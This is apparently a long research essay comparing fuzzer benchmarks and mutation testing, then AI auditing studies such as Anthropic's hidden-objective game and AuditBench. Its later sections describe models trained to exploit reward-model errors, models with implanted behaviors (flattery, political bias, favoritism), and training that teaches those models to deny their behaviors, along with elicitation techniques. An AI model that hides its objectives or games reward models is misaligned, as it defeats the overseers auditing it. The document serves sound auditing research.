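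FuzzBench measures every fuzzer's coverage with a tool that none of the fuzzers uses. This prevents the kind of bias that favored FishFuzz in its developers' experiment. For each program, FuzzBench's report shows how coverage grew over time and gives the Mann-Whitney test result and Â12 for every pair of fuzzers.

The report also ranks the fuzzers across all the programs and uses a statistical test to group those whose average ranks are too close to separate. In an experiment with 11 fuzzers, AFL++ had the best average rank, but the test could not distinguish it from the next six. Honggfuzz came first by the platform's other overall measure, which expresses each fuzzer's median coverage on each program as a percentage of the best median and averages these percentages. Metzman and colleagues repeated the experiment twice and got the same groups, although the order within them changed. Similarly,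 small leads often reversed in the nine repeated campaigns that Zhang and colleagues examined.

FuzzBench can also show what a user would lose by switching fuzzers. OSS-Fuzz used to run both libFuzzer and an improved version of it, Entropic, in the hope that each would find things the other missed. FuzzBench showed that Entropic covered 10,964 regions of code that libFuzzer didn't, while libFuzzer covered only 446 that Entropic didn't, so there was little reason to keep running plain libFuzzer.

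Fuzzers can differ much less in everyday use. OSS-Fuzz usually starts a fuzzer from a large collection of inputs that other fuzzers built up over years. When Metzman and colleagues used such collections as seeds, the worst fuzzer reached on average 97 percent as much code as the best one on each program, compared with 86 percent in the standard experiment. So a large lead on FuzzBench may mean little for a project that people have fuzzed for years, unless the last few percent of the code contains the remaining bugs.

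FuzzBench originally measured only coverage. Hazimeh and colleagues criticized this in 2020 because higher coverage doesn't always mean more bugs. By 2021 FuzzBench could also count bugs, and *SBFT Tool Competition 2023* (2023), a report on a fuzzing contest, describes the choice between coverage-based and bug-based experiments. The bugs are real but have no canaries, so FuzzBench has to group crashes by the bug that caused them.

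### When the benchmarks disagree

Both benchmarks rank honggfuzz near the top, but they rank AFL++ and MOpt differently. On Magma, MOpt was one of the two best fuzzers and AFL++ was mostly level with AFL. On FuzzBench, AFL++ came first and MOpt did slightly worse than AFL.

The choice of measure can't fully explain why AFL++ did better in the comparison of code coverage and MOpt in the comparison of bugs triggered, because Metzman and colleagues got similar results on FuzzBench when they counted bugs instead of measuring coverage. They suggest that the settings were more important.

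By default, AFL begins with a systematic stage that can take days, in which it tries changes such as flipping each bit of an input in turn. FuzzBench skips this stage, which makes AFL perform significantly better over 23 hours. MOpt has a mode that avoids much of the stage. It beat AFL when AFL had to complete the stage, but not when both skipped it. Some of MOpt's apparent advantage in other experiments may therefore have come from a setting that AFL's users could have changed.

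AFL++ also ran on FuzzBench with a feature that helps it get past comparisons in the code, but ran without it in the Magma experiment. The two teams used slightly different versions of the fuzzers, too. Even with a standard benchmark, two careful teams can rank the same fuzzers differently, and they still need to report every setting.

The main differences between the benchmarks themselves are these:

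| | Magma (2020 version) | FuzzBench |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 7 | 22 |
| Bugs | 118, each with a canary | Unknown number |
| Main measure | Bugs reached and triggered | Code coverage |
| Runs per fuzzer and program | 10 in the original study | 20 by default |
| Who pays for the computing | The researcher | Google |
| Protection against overfitting | New bugs and program versions | A varied set of programs |

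Magma's original experiment would cost roughly $4,000 at the cloud prices Metzman and colleagues give. The bigger expense is the labor of adding bugs by hand, though two undergraduates with no software security background added more than 60 in a semester.

### Too few bugs, and old ones

Metzman and colleagues object that Magma has too few bugs. Each program contains between seven and 22 bugs but has thousands of places where one could occur, so a fuzzer might win because it happens to be good at finding those particular bugs.

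Even fewer bugs can distinguish two fuzzers. Of the 43 bugs that the fuzzers triggered in 24 hours, every fuzzer consistently found the same 17. That leaves 26 bugs, fewer than four per program, for telling fuzzers apart by which bugs they find. Comparing how long fuzzers take to find each bug helps, because one may find an easy bug in a minute and another in five hours.

The evidence from Madadi and colleagues partly supports Magma. Bug rankings were more consistent on Magma than on the FuzzBench data, so putting more known bugs into each program seems to help. But coverage rankings on the FuzzBench data were more consistent than either set of bug rankings, so anyone who needs a stable overall ranking still has a good reason to measure coverage.

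Using old bugs creates a separate problem. If fuzzers like AFL found many of the bugs, a benchmark made from them will favor similar fuzzers. Bundt and colleagues warn that testing on known bugs may favor small improvements to existing methods over new methods that find different bugs.

Magma's developers ran fuzzers to show that the bugs they had put back could be triggered, and they concede that this may favor bugs that fuzzers can find. They say that adding each new triggering input to the benchmark should balance it over time. This helps only if people run new kinds of fuzzers on Magma, since more runs of the old kinds will mostly confirm bugs that those kinds are good at finding.

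In the original Magma study, only 54 of the 118 bugs had an input known to trigger them. A new fuzzer gets credit for triggering any of the other 64, so it has some room to show that it can do more. But later changes to a program may have made some of those bugs impossible to trigger, so the highest possible score is unknown.

### Overfitting

A fuzzer overfits a benchmark when its developers make changes that improve its results on the benchmark but not on other programs. Developers can do this unintentionally. If a team tries 50 small changes and keeps those that raise the score on the same 22 programs, some of the changes it keeps will have helped only because of peculiarities in those programs.

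Metzman and colleagues chose varied programs for FuzzBench, and argue that a fuzzer that does well on all of them will probably do well in general. This is plausible if the fuzzer's developers test it on FuzzBench only once. It is less convincing for AFL++, honggfuzz and libFuzzer, whose developers continually use FuzzBench to decide which changes to keep. A new fuzzer that loses to AFL++ on these programs might do as well as AFL++ on programs that neither team has seen.

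The same habit has improved the fuzzers. AFL++'s developers discovered through FuzzBench that code they borrowed from AFLFast was making their fuzzer worse, and OSS-Fuzz replaced AFL with AFL++ because of AFL++'s results on FuzzBench. Researchers can keep these benefits and still check for overfitting by holding back some programs for a final test. FuzzBench makes this fairly easy because it can run any program from OSS-Fuzz.

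Magma's main protection is that its developers can move the bugs to newer versions of the programs and add recent bugs, but this works only if somebody keeps doing it.

### Keeping the benchmarks working

Magma grew to 138 bugs in nine programs in 2021 and then changed little for four years. *The Impact of Magma* (Hazimeh, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the developers returned to it, 57 of those bugs no longer fitted the current code. Meanwhile, public databases had listed 246 new vulnerabilities in the same programs. For the 2025 version, Magma 1.3, the developers repaired most of the 57 and dropped 11 bugs, leaving 127. They also added tools that automate part of the work.

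In 24-hour experiments on the new version, AFL++ triggered 40 of the 127 bugs, honggfuzz 28 and libFuzzer 10. Together they triggered 43. Honggfuzz had ranked above AFL++ in 2020, but both the fuzzers and the benchmark had changed since then. The short paper also gives only totals, without a statistical test, so it is better evidence that the benchmark works than that AFL++ is now the better fuzzer.

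FuzzBench has fared worse. It had run more than 900 experiments by 2023, but Zhang and colleagues found that by 2025 it could no longer produce coverage reports, so they had to use results from 2021 to study coverage. When they requested 100 standard runs of AFL++ on each of 20 programs, only 50 to 68 per program lasted the full 23 hours. Researchers can run the platform on their own machines, but then they lose the free computing that made it attractive.

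### Realistic bugs in quantity

Magma has only a few bugs, though they are realistic. LAVA has many more, but they are easy to find. *FIXREVERTER*, a 2022 paper, describes an attempt to produce many realistic bugs by automatically undoing bug fixes.

FixReverter's developers studied how programmers had fixed real vulnerabilities and identified three common patterns. In one, the programmer adds a check that makes the program stop if something is wrong, for example if the size recorded in a file is larger than the amount of data it contains. FixReverter searches a program for code that looks like such a fix. If static analysis (examining the code without running it) indicates that removing the code would probably cause a bug, FixReverter removes it. The code may not have been added as a fix, since a programmer may have included the check from the start.

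The developers used this method to build RevBugBench, which has nearly 8,000 bugs in ten programs, and made it available through FuzzBench. Programmers do forget checks, and the resulting bugs can't be recognized by a special constant. FixReverter can also remove checks anywhere in a program, so its bugs don't have to lie on the path of one recorded run.

Five fuzzers together found 219 of the bugs, about 3 percent, and 19 percent of those were found by only one fuzzer. That leaves about 42 bugs that can show a clear difference between fuzzers, which is more than Magma's 26 but far fewer than the total suggests. The bugs that no fuzzer found may be hard to find, or they may not be bugs at all, because another part of the program may still prevent the failure. As with Magma's unconfirmed bugs, a fuzzer may miss one because there is nothing to find. The same uncertainty applies to mutants on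 a larger scale.

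## Can mutation testing supply the missing bugs?

Mutation testing automatically produces thousands of small bugs. A tool makes copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small change to the code, and checks which ones the program's tests detect. A mutant is roughly equivalent to a model with an implanted behavior in AI auditing. Software engineers mostly use mutants to judge test suites, but researchers have recently used them to compare fuzzers too.

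### Mutants of a five-line function

*Lecture 2*, from a software engineering course, uses a function that returns the smaller of two numbers:

```
int min(int a, int b) {
  if (a < b)
    return a;
  return b;
}
```

Suppose a test calls min(1, 2) and checks that the answer is 1. If the tool changes "<" to ">", the function returns 2 and the test fails. Testers then say the test has killed the mutant. Another mutant might always return b. The same test kills it, but a test that calls min(2, 1) doesn't, because b is the right answer for that call.

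The mutation score is the percentage of mutants that a set of tests kills. The two tests together kill both mutants, so their score is 100 percent. Suppose the tool also changes "<" to "<=". This version chooses a different variable only when a and b are equal, so it always returns the same value as the original. No test can kill such an equivalent mutant. The score falls to 67 percent, although the tests are as good as before.

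A test covers a mutant if it runs the changed code, but it kills the mutant only if it detects the change. Without their checks, the two tests would still run every line of the function but would kill nothing, because none of the three mutants makes the program crash. A fuzzer that looks only for crashes would miss all three for the same reason.

### Do mutants behave like real bugs?

Mutation testing assumes that competent programmers write nearly correct code, so most real faults are a small edit away from the correct version. It also assumes that tests which catch simple faults will usually catch complex ones, which is called the coupling effect. For example, a test with an empty list as input will probably expose a missing check for empty lists even if the programmer made two other mistakes in the same function.

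*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) examined 357 faults that developers had fixed in five Java programs. For each fault, the researchers compared test suites with and without the test that exposed it. If adding that test also killed additional mutants, they counted the fault as coupled to those mutants. They found this coupling for 73 percent of the faults. Another 10 percent would have needed new or stronger kinds of mutation, and the remaining 17 percent were not coupled to mutants at all. Suites that killed more mutants also tended to detect more real faults, even after the researchers accounted for coverage.

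Other studies are less encouraging. *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (Papadakis, Shin and colleagues, 2018) found that the suites with the highest mutation scores detected significantly more real faults than random suites of the same size, but that the overall correlation was weak. Both can be true if only the highest scores make much difference. *Using controlled numbers of real faults and mutants* (Paterson, Kapfhammer and colleagues, 2018) studied how to order tests so that they reveal faults early. It found that real faults took longer to find than mutants, and concluded that mutants were not a good substitute.

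In an early comparison, Andrews and two coauthors (2005) found that mutants resembled real faults, while faults inserted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones. So inserting bugs by hand doesn't necessarily make them more realistic.

*Vulnerability Mimicking Mutants* (2023) compared 16,409 mutants with 45 real security vulnerabilities by checking which tests each one caused to fail. For 25 of the vulnerabilities, at least one mutant caused exactly the same tests to fail. But only 646 mutants, about 4 percent, matched a vulnerability this closely, and 83 percent shared no failing test with any of the 45. A large set of mutants therefore often contains a good imitation of a given vulnerability, but it also contains many faults that resemble none of the vulnerabilities.

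Mutants also represent some kinds of fault better than others. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) warns that the standard changes may produce too many simple arithmetic and logical mistakes and too few faults in algorithms or data structures. Replacing a wrong algorithm with the right one may take hundreds of edits.

Overall, the evidence justifies using mutants to find out whether one test suite is much better than another, but it doesn't show that a suite with a mutation score of 62 percent will find more real bugs than one with 60 percent.

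### Why mutants are expensive for fuzzers

An ordinary test suite is a fixed set of tests, so a tool can record which lines each test runs and skip the tests that never reach the mutated line. A fuzzer, however, generates its inputs as it runs. Some fuzzers also analyze the program for suspicious code and direct inputs toward it, so the mutation may change which inputs they generate. Researchers would therefore have to run a fuzzer on each mutant to find out whether it kills that mutant.

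*Mutation Analysis* (2022), by Rahul Gopinath, Philipp Görz and Alex Groce, argues that mutants could help with two thirds of the main open problems in fuzzing research, but identifies the computation required as a major obstacle. Görz, Mathis and colleagues later compared four fuzzers on 141,278 mutants in *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* (2022). A single 24-hour run on each mutant would have taken 387 years of processor time per fuzzer, and ten runs almost 3,900, but their evaluation took 4.09.

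### How Görz and colleagues reduced the cost

They used seven fuzzing targets from OSS-Fuzz. Two are from c-ares, a library for looking up internet addresses, and the others are from curl, libevent, the image encoder guetzli, the font converter woff2 and the regular expression library re2. Their tool could make 31 kinds of change. Some are classic mutations, such as deleting an assignment. Others imitate security bugs, for example by reserving 16 bytes too few when the program asks for memory.

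To check whether these mutations resemble real vulnerabilities, the researchers took the 100 most recent CVEs that had a public fix in C or C++ code. For 71 of them, one of the mutations would bring the vulnerability back. For example, one fix had added a check that a size was at least 4, and a mutation could change the 4 to 0. The count somewhat overstates the resemblance. Many fixes added a check that rejects bad input, and the matching mutation reverses that check. The program then accepts bad input but also rejects good input, which makes the fault much more conspicuous than the original.

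The researchers then saved time in two ways.

The researchers tested each fuzzer in two stages. It first ran 13 times on the unmodified program, for 48 hours each time. The researchers took the run that covered the median number of mutants and tried its saved inputs on the mutants. This quickly killed the easy ones, which crash as soon as a suitable input reaches them. The fuzzer then started from the same inputs and had one hour to try to kill the remaining mutants. That hour gave fuzzers that can recognize and target suspicious code a chance to do so.

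The researchers combined many mutations into one program, called a supermutant, and fuzzed them together. Mutations that an input had already reached could share a supermutant only if no saved input ran more than one of them. On each saved input, the supermutant therefore behaves like a program with at most one mutation. Mutations that no input had reached were put into random groups of 100. Pooling reduced the 141,278 mutants to 37,146 supermutants.

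If a fuzzer never crashed a supermutant, the researchers counted every mutation in it as a survivor. If the fuzzer did crash it, they checked which mutations the crashing input had run. When there were several, they split the supermutant and tried the input on the resulting mutants to see which ones it killed. They then fuzzed the surviving mutations again.

Fuzzers might overreport crashes, so the researchers reran each reported input on plain copies of the original program and the mutant. They counted a kill only if the original exited without an error and the mutant exited with a different status code.

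Pooling can still give a wrong result if one mutation hides another. For example, one mutation might make the program stop reading a file before it reaches the point where another would have crashed it. Görz and colleagues argue that this should be rare, since the first mutation must prevent the crash without ever causing one itself. Unexpected overlaps were uncommon on six of the targets, but on curl they affected between 3,852 and 5,836 mutants, depending on the fuzzer. This happened because a mutation that broke an ordinary web request made curl retry with a newer protocol, which ran different code.

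As a check, they took 690 mutants that the fuzzers had covered but not killed, ran every fuzzer on each one separately for 24 hours, and killed only three. This is good evidence that an hour was enough and that pooling had hidden few kills among covered mutants. The check doesn't test the random groups of 100, which contained mutations no fuzzer had reached.

### Which fuzzer killed the most mutants?

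The main experiment took 16.36 years of processor time, or just under a month on four servers with 52 cores each.

| Fuzzer | Mutants covered | Mutants killed | Killed with AddressSanitizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFL++ | 30.9% | 8.8% | 9.1% |
| honggfuzz | 30.4% | 8.7% | 9.0% |
| AFL | 24.6% | 8.4% | 8.5% |
| libFuzzer | 25.9% | 7.5% | 7.9% |

Görz and colleagues conclude that AFL++ and honggfuzz are both solid choices, and the figures don't support a stronger claim. AFL++ killed 12,378 mutants and honggfuzz 12,287, but without curl, honggfuzz would have led by 135. The totals also rest on one set of saved inputs per fuzzer and target, so they don't show how much the result would change if someone repeated the experiment. It could change a lot, since AFL's 13 runs on guetzli covered anywhere from 2,500 to 12,000 mutants.

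On the six targets other than re2, the four fuzzers finish in the same order whether one counts mutants covered or mutants killed. With re2 included, AFL appears to have killed more mutants than libFuzzer while covering fewer, because of a fault in the experiment. AFL crashed on most of the re2 mutants, which lowered its coverage there.

This is less surprising given that inputs saved from fuzzing the unmodified program accounted for 97.5 percent of the mutants the four fuzzers killed between them. The extra hour on the mutants added very little. None of these fuzzers tries to predict where bugs are, so their mutation scores mostly depend on how much code they reach. The score would be more informative for a fuzzer that targets suspicious code, since coverage doesn't measure that.

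### Reaching a fault and noticing it

A kill rate below 9 percent seems poor for tools that have found tens of thousands of real bugs. AFL++ never ran the code containing 69 percent of the mutants, and it ran the code containing another 22 percent without detecting anything wrong.

Much of the code that the fuzzers missed was probably unreachable for any fuzzer, because a harness calls only some of a library's functions. The two c-ares targets, for example, have the same 4,822 mutants, but the four fuzzers together covered 88 of them through one harness and 941 through the other.

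To find out why covered mutants survived, the researchers examined 100 of them by hand. Eleven were equivalent to the original program, in line with earlier estimates of 10 to 23 percent. Five might have crashed on the right input. The other 84 changed what the program did but were unlikely to crash it. So the low score largely reflects what fuzzers can detect. It may also reflect which inputs they tried, since the manual check doesn't show whether any fuzzer triggered the changed behavior in those 84 mutants.

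Görz and colleagues reply that only relative scores matter when comparing fuzzers, and that mutants no fuzzer can detect lower every score without changing their ranking. They also regard the low scores as a finding about fuzzing, since a user with the same tools would miss the same faults. They think fuzzing researchers would now gain more from better failure detection than from more coverage.

The reply works for comparing complete fuzzing setups, but less well for comparing how well two fuzzers choose inputs. A fuzzer gets no credit for making a program give wrong answers unless something checks the answers. The researchers suggest fixing this by running each input on both the mutant and the original to see whether they behave differently.

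Sanitizers are a partial solution. When the researchers repeated the experiment with AddressSanitizer, which detects many kinds of memory error, the share of mutants killed rose by at most 0.4 percentage points. This understates the benefit, because every fuzzer covered only about half as many guetzli mutants as before. On the other six targets, AFL++ killed 21 percent more mutants with the sanitizer than without. It improved most on mutants that delete a function call, where its kills rose from 193 to 838. *Fuzzing-based Mutation Testing of C/C++ Software in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) points out that sanitizers also slow the program down, so the fuzzer tries fewer inputs.

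Later work more cleanly separates reaching a bug from detecting it. In *An empirical evaluation of fuzz targets using mutation testing*, Garcia and Souza ran the saved inputs for ten harnesses from Bitcoin Core, the main Bitcoin software, on 726 mutants. They then deleted the harnesses' assertions, which stop the program if a result is wrong, and ran the same inputs again.

One harness tests a division function by calculating the answer a second way and comparing the results. It killed all 24 of its mutants with the assertions and none without them. Another harness encodes an address, decodes it, and checks that nothing has changed. Its score fell from 82 to 44 percent when the assertions were removed. The two harnesses that had never contained assertions scored 26 and 19 percent. Both rounds used the same inputs, so kills were lost only because the harnesses no longer detected the mutants'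 wrong behavior. The ten harnesses all come from one unusually well-tested project, so these results don't establish how large the effect is elsewhere.

*MOTIF* (2024) describes a tool that fuzzes a mutant and the original function together and compares their outputs. The tool was given mutants that the existing tests had missed in two libraries used in commercial satellites, and it killed on average 36 percent of them in one library and 41 percent in the other. These figures aren't comparable with the 9 percent for AFL++, because MOTIF tests individual functions directly. But they show that fuzzing can expose many faults that never cause a crash.

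Most projects make no such comparison. *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 63.9 percent of 1,068 harnesses in OSS-Fuzz rely on crashes alone. For these projects, a low mutation score describes fairly accurately what their fuzzing would catch.

Developers can also decide what to fix by subtracting the mutation score from coverage, a difference that Jain, Kalburgi and colleagues (2023) call the oracle gap in *Mind the Gap*. The tests for Bitcoin Core's transaction-checking code covered 98.7 percent of statements but killed only about 76 percent of mutants. For the equivalent code in Algorand, another cryptocurrency, coverage was 90 percent, but the tests killed 99.7 percent of mutants. Bitcoin's developers would therefore gain more from adding stronger checks to their tests than from reaching more code. In a separate set of Java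 projects, Jain and colleagues examined 26 files with high coverage and very low mutation scores. The tests for 19 of them lacked necessary assertions. The other seven were false alarms, caused for example by mutations to the text of log messages.

### What mutants add to a list of known bugs

The most obvious advantage of mutation testing is quantity. The four fuzzers in the study by Görz and colleagues killed 13,053 different mutants, and all four killed 78.6 percent of these. The other 2,800 or so can help to distinguish the fuzzers, compared with 26 bugs in the original Magma experiment and about 42 in FixReverter's benchmark. But 2,800 mutants are much weaker evidence than 2,800 unrelated bugs, because a fuzzer that reaches one new function may kill dozens of mutants there with a single input.

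Mutants also don't depend on which bugs people have already found. Suppose a project's developers run AFL before every release and fix whatever it finds. Those bugs never appear in a public database, so a benchmark built from the database will underrate AFL. The developers might then replace AFL with a fuzzer that scores higher on the benchmark but misses the bugs AFL caught. Mutation tools avoid this dependence on known bugs by changing code wherever one of their patterns fits. People still choose the patterns, so some bias remains.

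Finally, mutants leave less room for overfitting, because a team would struggle to tune its fuzzer to thousands of faults spread throughout a program. Developers can also generate mutants of the software they want to fuzz instead of relying on someone else's choice of programs. But a team can overfit to a fixed set of programs by tuning its fuzzer to cover them well, because coverage accounts for nearly all the kills.

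The method has since become easier to use. *SBFT Tool Competition 2024* (2024) describes how the organizers of a fuzzing contest built mutation scores into FuzzBench and used them to evaluate five fuzzers in 24-hour runs. As a secondary measure, they reported how many mutants each fuzzer covered, so readers could tell whether a low-scoring fuzzer had failed to reach the mutants or had reached them without detecting them.

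## How have auditing agents been compared so far?

A mutation tool can generate a hundred thousand faulty programs with almost no human effort. Researchers comparing auditing methods have had far fewer targets, because implanting a behavior in an AI model takes thousands of training examples and a check that the training worked. One of the first comparisons used a single model and human auditors.

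### Four teams and one model

In the auditing game of Marks and colleagues (early 2025), Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams of researchers to find it. The objective was to exploit errors in reward models, which are AI models that score another model's answers during training. For example, if reward models wrongly favored answers that recommend bottled water, the model would recommend bottled water.

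Three of the four teams found the objective. These three could examine the model's internals and search its training data, a small part of which described the errors. Their methods included interpretability tools, which analyze the calculations inside a model, and interrogations that got the model to reveal secret information. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model, and failed. The organizers had restricted its access to check that the objective was hard enough to find.

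This suggests that access to the training data helps a great deal, but it compares only three teams with one, and the fourth team had different members as well as less access. Giving the fourth team the training data now would not show whether it helps them, because they already know the answer. All four teams also investigated the same model, so the game did not measure how often a team would report a hidden objective in a model that had none.

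### Anthropic's three agents

In July 2025, Anthropic introduced three auditing agents, each with a different job and its own test.

The investigator agent played the same game as the human teams. It could chat with the target, search the training data and use interpretability tools. In one run, it used the interpretability tools to find signs that the target recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this itself. But under realistic conditions it won only 13 percent of its runs, partly because it tended to stick to an early hypothesis.

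Anthropic then ran many investigators in parallel and had an outer agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate from 13 to 42 percent. This threefold increase could come from having many more tries. If each run independently has a 13 percent chance of success, at least one of four runs will succeed 43 percent of the time, and at least one of ten will succeed 75 percent of the time.

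Extra runs don't guarantee success, since the outer agent still has to pick the right answer out of several wrong ones or piece it together from partial findings. A fairer baseline would be the same number of runs combined by a simple rule, such as submitting the most common answer. The jump from 13 to 42 percent shows how much many runs can help a user, but researchers can't tell from it whether this way of combining them is any good.

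Another of the agents writes behavioral evaluations, which measure how often a model shows a particular behavior, such as agreeing with users who are wrong. Anthropic gave the agent a written description of a behavior and tested whether its evaluation could distinguish a model with that behavior from one without it. The evaluation could do so in 88 percent of runs, and most of the failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviors.

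This agent had an easier task than the investigator because it was told from the start what to look for. But its test included an ordinary model for comparison, which the hidden-objective game lacked, so an evaluation that reported the behavior in every model would have failed.

The red-teaming agent holds hundreds of probing conversations with a target, without a description of the behavior it is looking for. Anthropic developed it for the alignment assessment of Claude 4. In tests, it uncovered seven of ten implanted behaviors, but a person had to review the many possibly concerning transcripts it produced.

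An agent that forwarded every conversation to a human reader would rarely miss anything, but the reader would have to find the behaviors unaided. Anyone comparing agents that select transcripts for human review therefore needs to know how many behaviors each agent finds and how many transcripts a person has to read to find each one.

### Developing an agent on its own test

Anthropic says it developed and tested the investigator on the same game. Its researchers took precautions against overfitting, but they warn that the results may still be unrepresentative.

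The danger is greater than with FuzzBench, whose users tune their fuzzers on 22 programs. Here the developers used a single model for both development and testing, and they knew what was hidden in it. Instructions that often succeeded in this game might encourage the agent to search the training data for anything strange. That works well on this model, but the same instructions might be useless on a model whose training data looks normal.

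Using only one target also limits what we can learn from the game about tools. Anthropic found that interpretability tools and training-data search were key to winning, but that may be true only of models whose training data contains documents about the secret. Auditors outside the company that built a model may also have no access to its training data.

### Fifty-six targets

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench so that researchers could compare tools on many targets. They chose 14 behaviors, some of which, such as constant flattery, appear in almost every conversation, while others appear only in certain circumstances. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers but treats everyone else normally, and another subtly favors Russia's interests when it discusses policy.

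The researchers implanted each behavior in two ways, each time starting from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. In transcript distillation, they trained the model on conversations that demonstrated the behavior, mixed with ordinary ones. In synthetic document fine-tuning, they trained it on 40,000 invented documents about PRISM-4, a fictional AI system with the behavior. The model then acted as PRISM-4.

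A target that admits its secret when asked is too easy to audit. At this stage, models trained on documents confessed in response to about 51 percent of test prompts, and models trained on conversations to about 9 percent. The researchers therefore trained every target to keep quiet, again in two ways:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gave the target interrogations to imitate, after an AI model had rewritten the answers to remove any confessions.
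- Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) used both versions of an answer, with the denial marked as good and the confession as bad.

After KTO, the targets confessed to no more than about 2 percent of the prompts.

The 56 targets cover every combination of 14 behaviors, two ways of implanting them and two ways of preventing confession. The researchers checked that every target showed its behavior more strongly than the original Llama did. Many of the bugs in the original Magma had not passed an equivalent check.

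### Thirteen sets of tools

The auditing agent in AuditBench runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It keeps a log of its observations and a list of behaviors it suspects. In the default configuration, it can only chat with the target, though it can also set the target's system prompt. Each of the other 12 configurations gives it one extra tool:

| Tool | How it works |
|---|---|
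| Prefilling | The agent writes the first words of the target's reply, and the target has to continue from there |
| User sampling | The target writes a message as the user instead of replying to one |
| Text completion | The target continues a piece of plain text outside any conversation |
| Scaffolded prefilling, scaffolded user sampling, scaffolded text completion | A helper model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs for the technique, and the agent gets all the target's responses at once |
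| Petri transcripts | The agent can read conversations that Petri has already held with the target, along with a judge's summaries |
| Steering vectors (two versions) | The tool adds a fixed pattern to the target's internal activity to push its replies in some direction, such as toward honesty, and the agent sees the normal and altered replies together |
| Sparse autoencoder | The tool breaks the target's internal activity into labeled features, such as "AI governance", and lists the active ones |
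| Activation oracle | Another AI model describes the target's internal activity in words |
| Logit lens | The tool shows which words the target would be likely to produce if its calculation stopped partway through |

The two steering tools and the last three in the table are white-box, meaning they need access to the target's internals. The others are black-box.

User sampling can reveal a model's behavior because a model that learns from conversations also learns what the users in them are like. When the helper model asked the target that favors Anthropic's researchers to write messages as a user, some of the invented users said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then checked how the target treated people from different AI companies and discovered the favoritism. With scaffolded user sampling, the agent identified this behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the target and 14 of 16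 on another, while the default agent rarely found it.

### Which tools helped?

Sheshadri and colleagues ran each configuration 16 times on each target, for 896 runs per configuration and 11,648 in all. A run counted as a success if the AI judge accepted any of the agent's ten guesses.

In the revised version of the paper, the default agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of its runs. The three scaffolded tools did best, with success rates of 58.0, 53.2 and 51.6 percent, ahead of every white-box tool. With Petri's transcripts, the agent succeeded in 30.9 percent of its runs, a lower rate than with chat alone.

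The averages hide large differences between behaviors. The default agent reliably found flattery, self-promotion and attempts to form an emotional bond with the user, because the targets showed them in nearly every reply. It often missed behaviors that depended on context. A tool that helps only with hidden behaviors can therefore be more useful than its average suggests. Similarly, fuzzers may differ mainly in how often they find a few rare bugs.

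One of the harder behaviors was skepticism toward AI regulation, which the target expressed only when discussing specific laws. On one version of this target, the default agent succeeded in one run out of 16. With a sparse autoencoder, it succeeded in eight, because several active features were about AI governance, which led the agent to ask about policy.

On the same target, the activation oracle succeeded in 14 runs, and scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion, which don't need access to the model's internals, succeeded in 15 each. Comparing the sparse autoencoder only with chat would have made it look more impressive. Someone deciding whether to build a white-box tool should compare it with the best black-box tool, because chat alone is much weaker.

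The researchers did tune the white-box tools a fair amount. They tried nine steering-vector strengths and 11 thresholds for filtering the sparse autoencoder's output, and chose the ones that produced the most useful evidence without too much noise. They still think more work could improve the results. The comparison therefore shows how well these versions worked with this agent, and a better way of presenting the same internal information could change the ranking.

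### Was Petri a fair baseline?

For the 30.9 percent figure, a different agent had to work out the behavior from conversations Petri had already held, so the figure does not measure how well Petri works as an auditor.

To produce the transcripts, the researchers ran Petri three times on each of its 106 default seed instructions, with Haiku 4.5 as the auditor and a limit of 15 turns. A judge scored the about 318 conversations with each target, and the agent could read the 50 that scored highest for concerning or bizarre behavior.

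Sheshadri and colleagues point out that most of the default seeds create opportunities for sabotage, which has little to do with most of the 14 behaviors. Someone who suspected a model of being too flattering, or biased about regulation, would write different seeds. Petri also ran with a small model as its auditor. The result is still useful to someone planning to run Petri with its default settings and pass the output to another agent, especially since agents with the summaries did less probing of their own, but it isn't evidence that Petri is worse than a simple chat agent.

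### An equal budget that isn't quite equal

Every agent in AuditBench could write up to 25,000 tokens, but agents with scaffolded tools could do much more within that limit. One short request to these tools can return 100 replies from the target, whereas the default agent has to write a new message for each reply. The helper model also does a lot of reasoning that doesn't count toward the agent's limit.

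Fuzzer comparisons had the same problem, because giving each fuzzer the same number of inputs favored those that took longer to choose them. An auditor who pays for every model call would want to compare tools at equal cost, which might shrink the scaffolded tools' lead. If model calls are cheap and the auditor has little time, the existing comparison is more relevant.

It is also unclear which part of a scaffolded tool helps most. The technique itself seems to add little. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a regular review of new research, the three techniques barely improved on chat when the agent used them without the helper model. The advantage may come from the helper's varied ideas, or simply from seeing many more replies.

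A 14th configuration could test this. The helper would write 100 varied chat messages and send them to the target without prefilling or any other special technique. If the agent succeeded in half of its runs, people with only normal access to a model could get most of the benefit. If it did no better than the default agent, the special techniques would matter, but only in combination with the helper. Schloegel and colleagues tested DARWIN's evolutionary algorithm in much the same way.

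The ranking may also depend on the auditor. The same review describes Haiku 4.5 as "quite weak" and warns that the findings might not generalize. A more capable agent might think of 100 good prompts by itself, and then the helper would add little. AuditBench likewise says that scaffolding may matter less as agents improve.

### A mistake in half of the targets' training

Sheshadri and colleagues announced AuditBench in March 2026 and later revised the paper. The revision describes an error in the original targets.

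After their first experiments, the researchers had an AI model search 11,060 transcripts for strange behavior that nobody had implanted. In 2,240 of them, about a fifth, the target continued past the end of its reply and wrote the user's next message, often reacting to what it had just said. All but five of these transcripts came from targets trained with KTO, the method that teaches a model to prefer denials to confessions.

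The researchers traced the problem to the KTO training data. On average, the answer marked as good was a user's message in 11.2 percent of the training pairs, so the targets had learned to write users' messages. The team corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated all the experiments. Before the correction, the worst target wrote a user's message in 66.3 percent of its responses to a set of test prompts. Afterward, the detector flagged 0.6 percent, and those were false positives.

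The March results probably came from the faulty targets. They differ little from the revised ones:

| | March 2026 | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Runs per target and configuration | 16 | 16 |
| Guesses per run | Up to 10 | Up to 10 |
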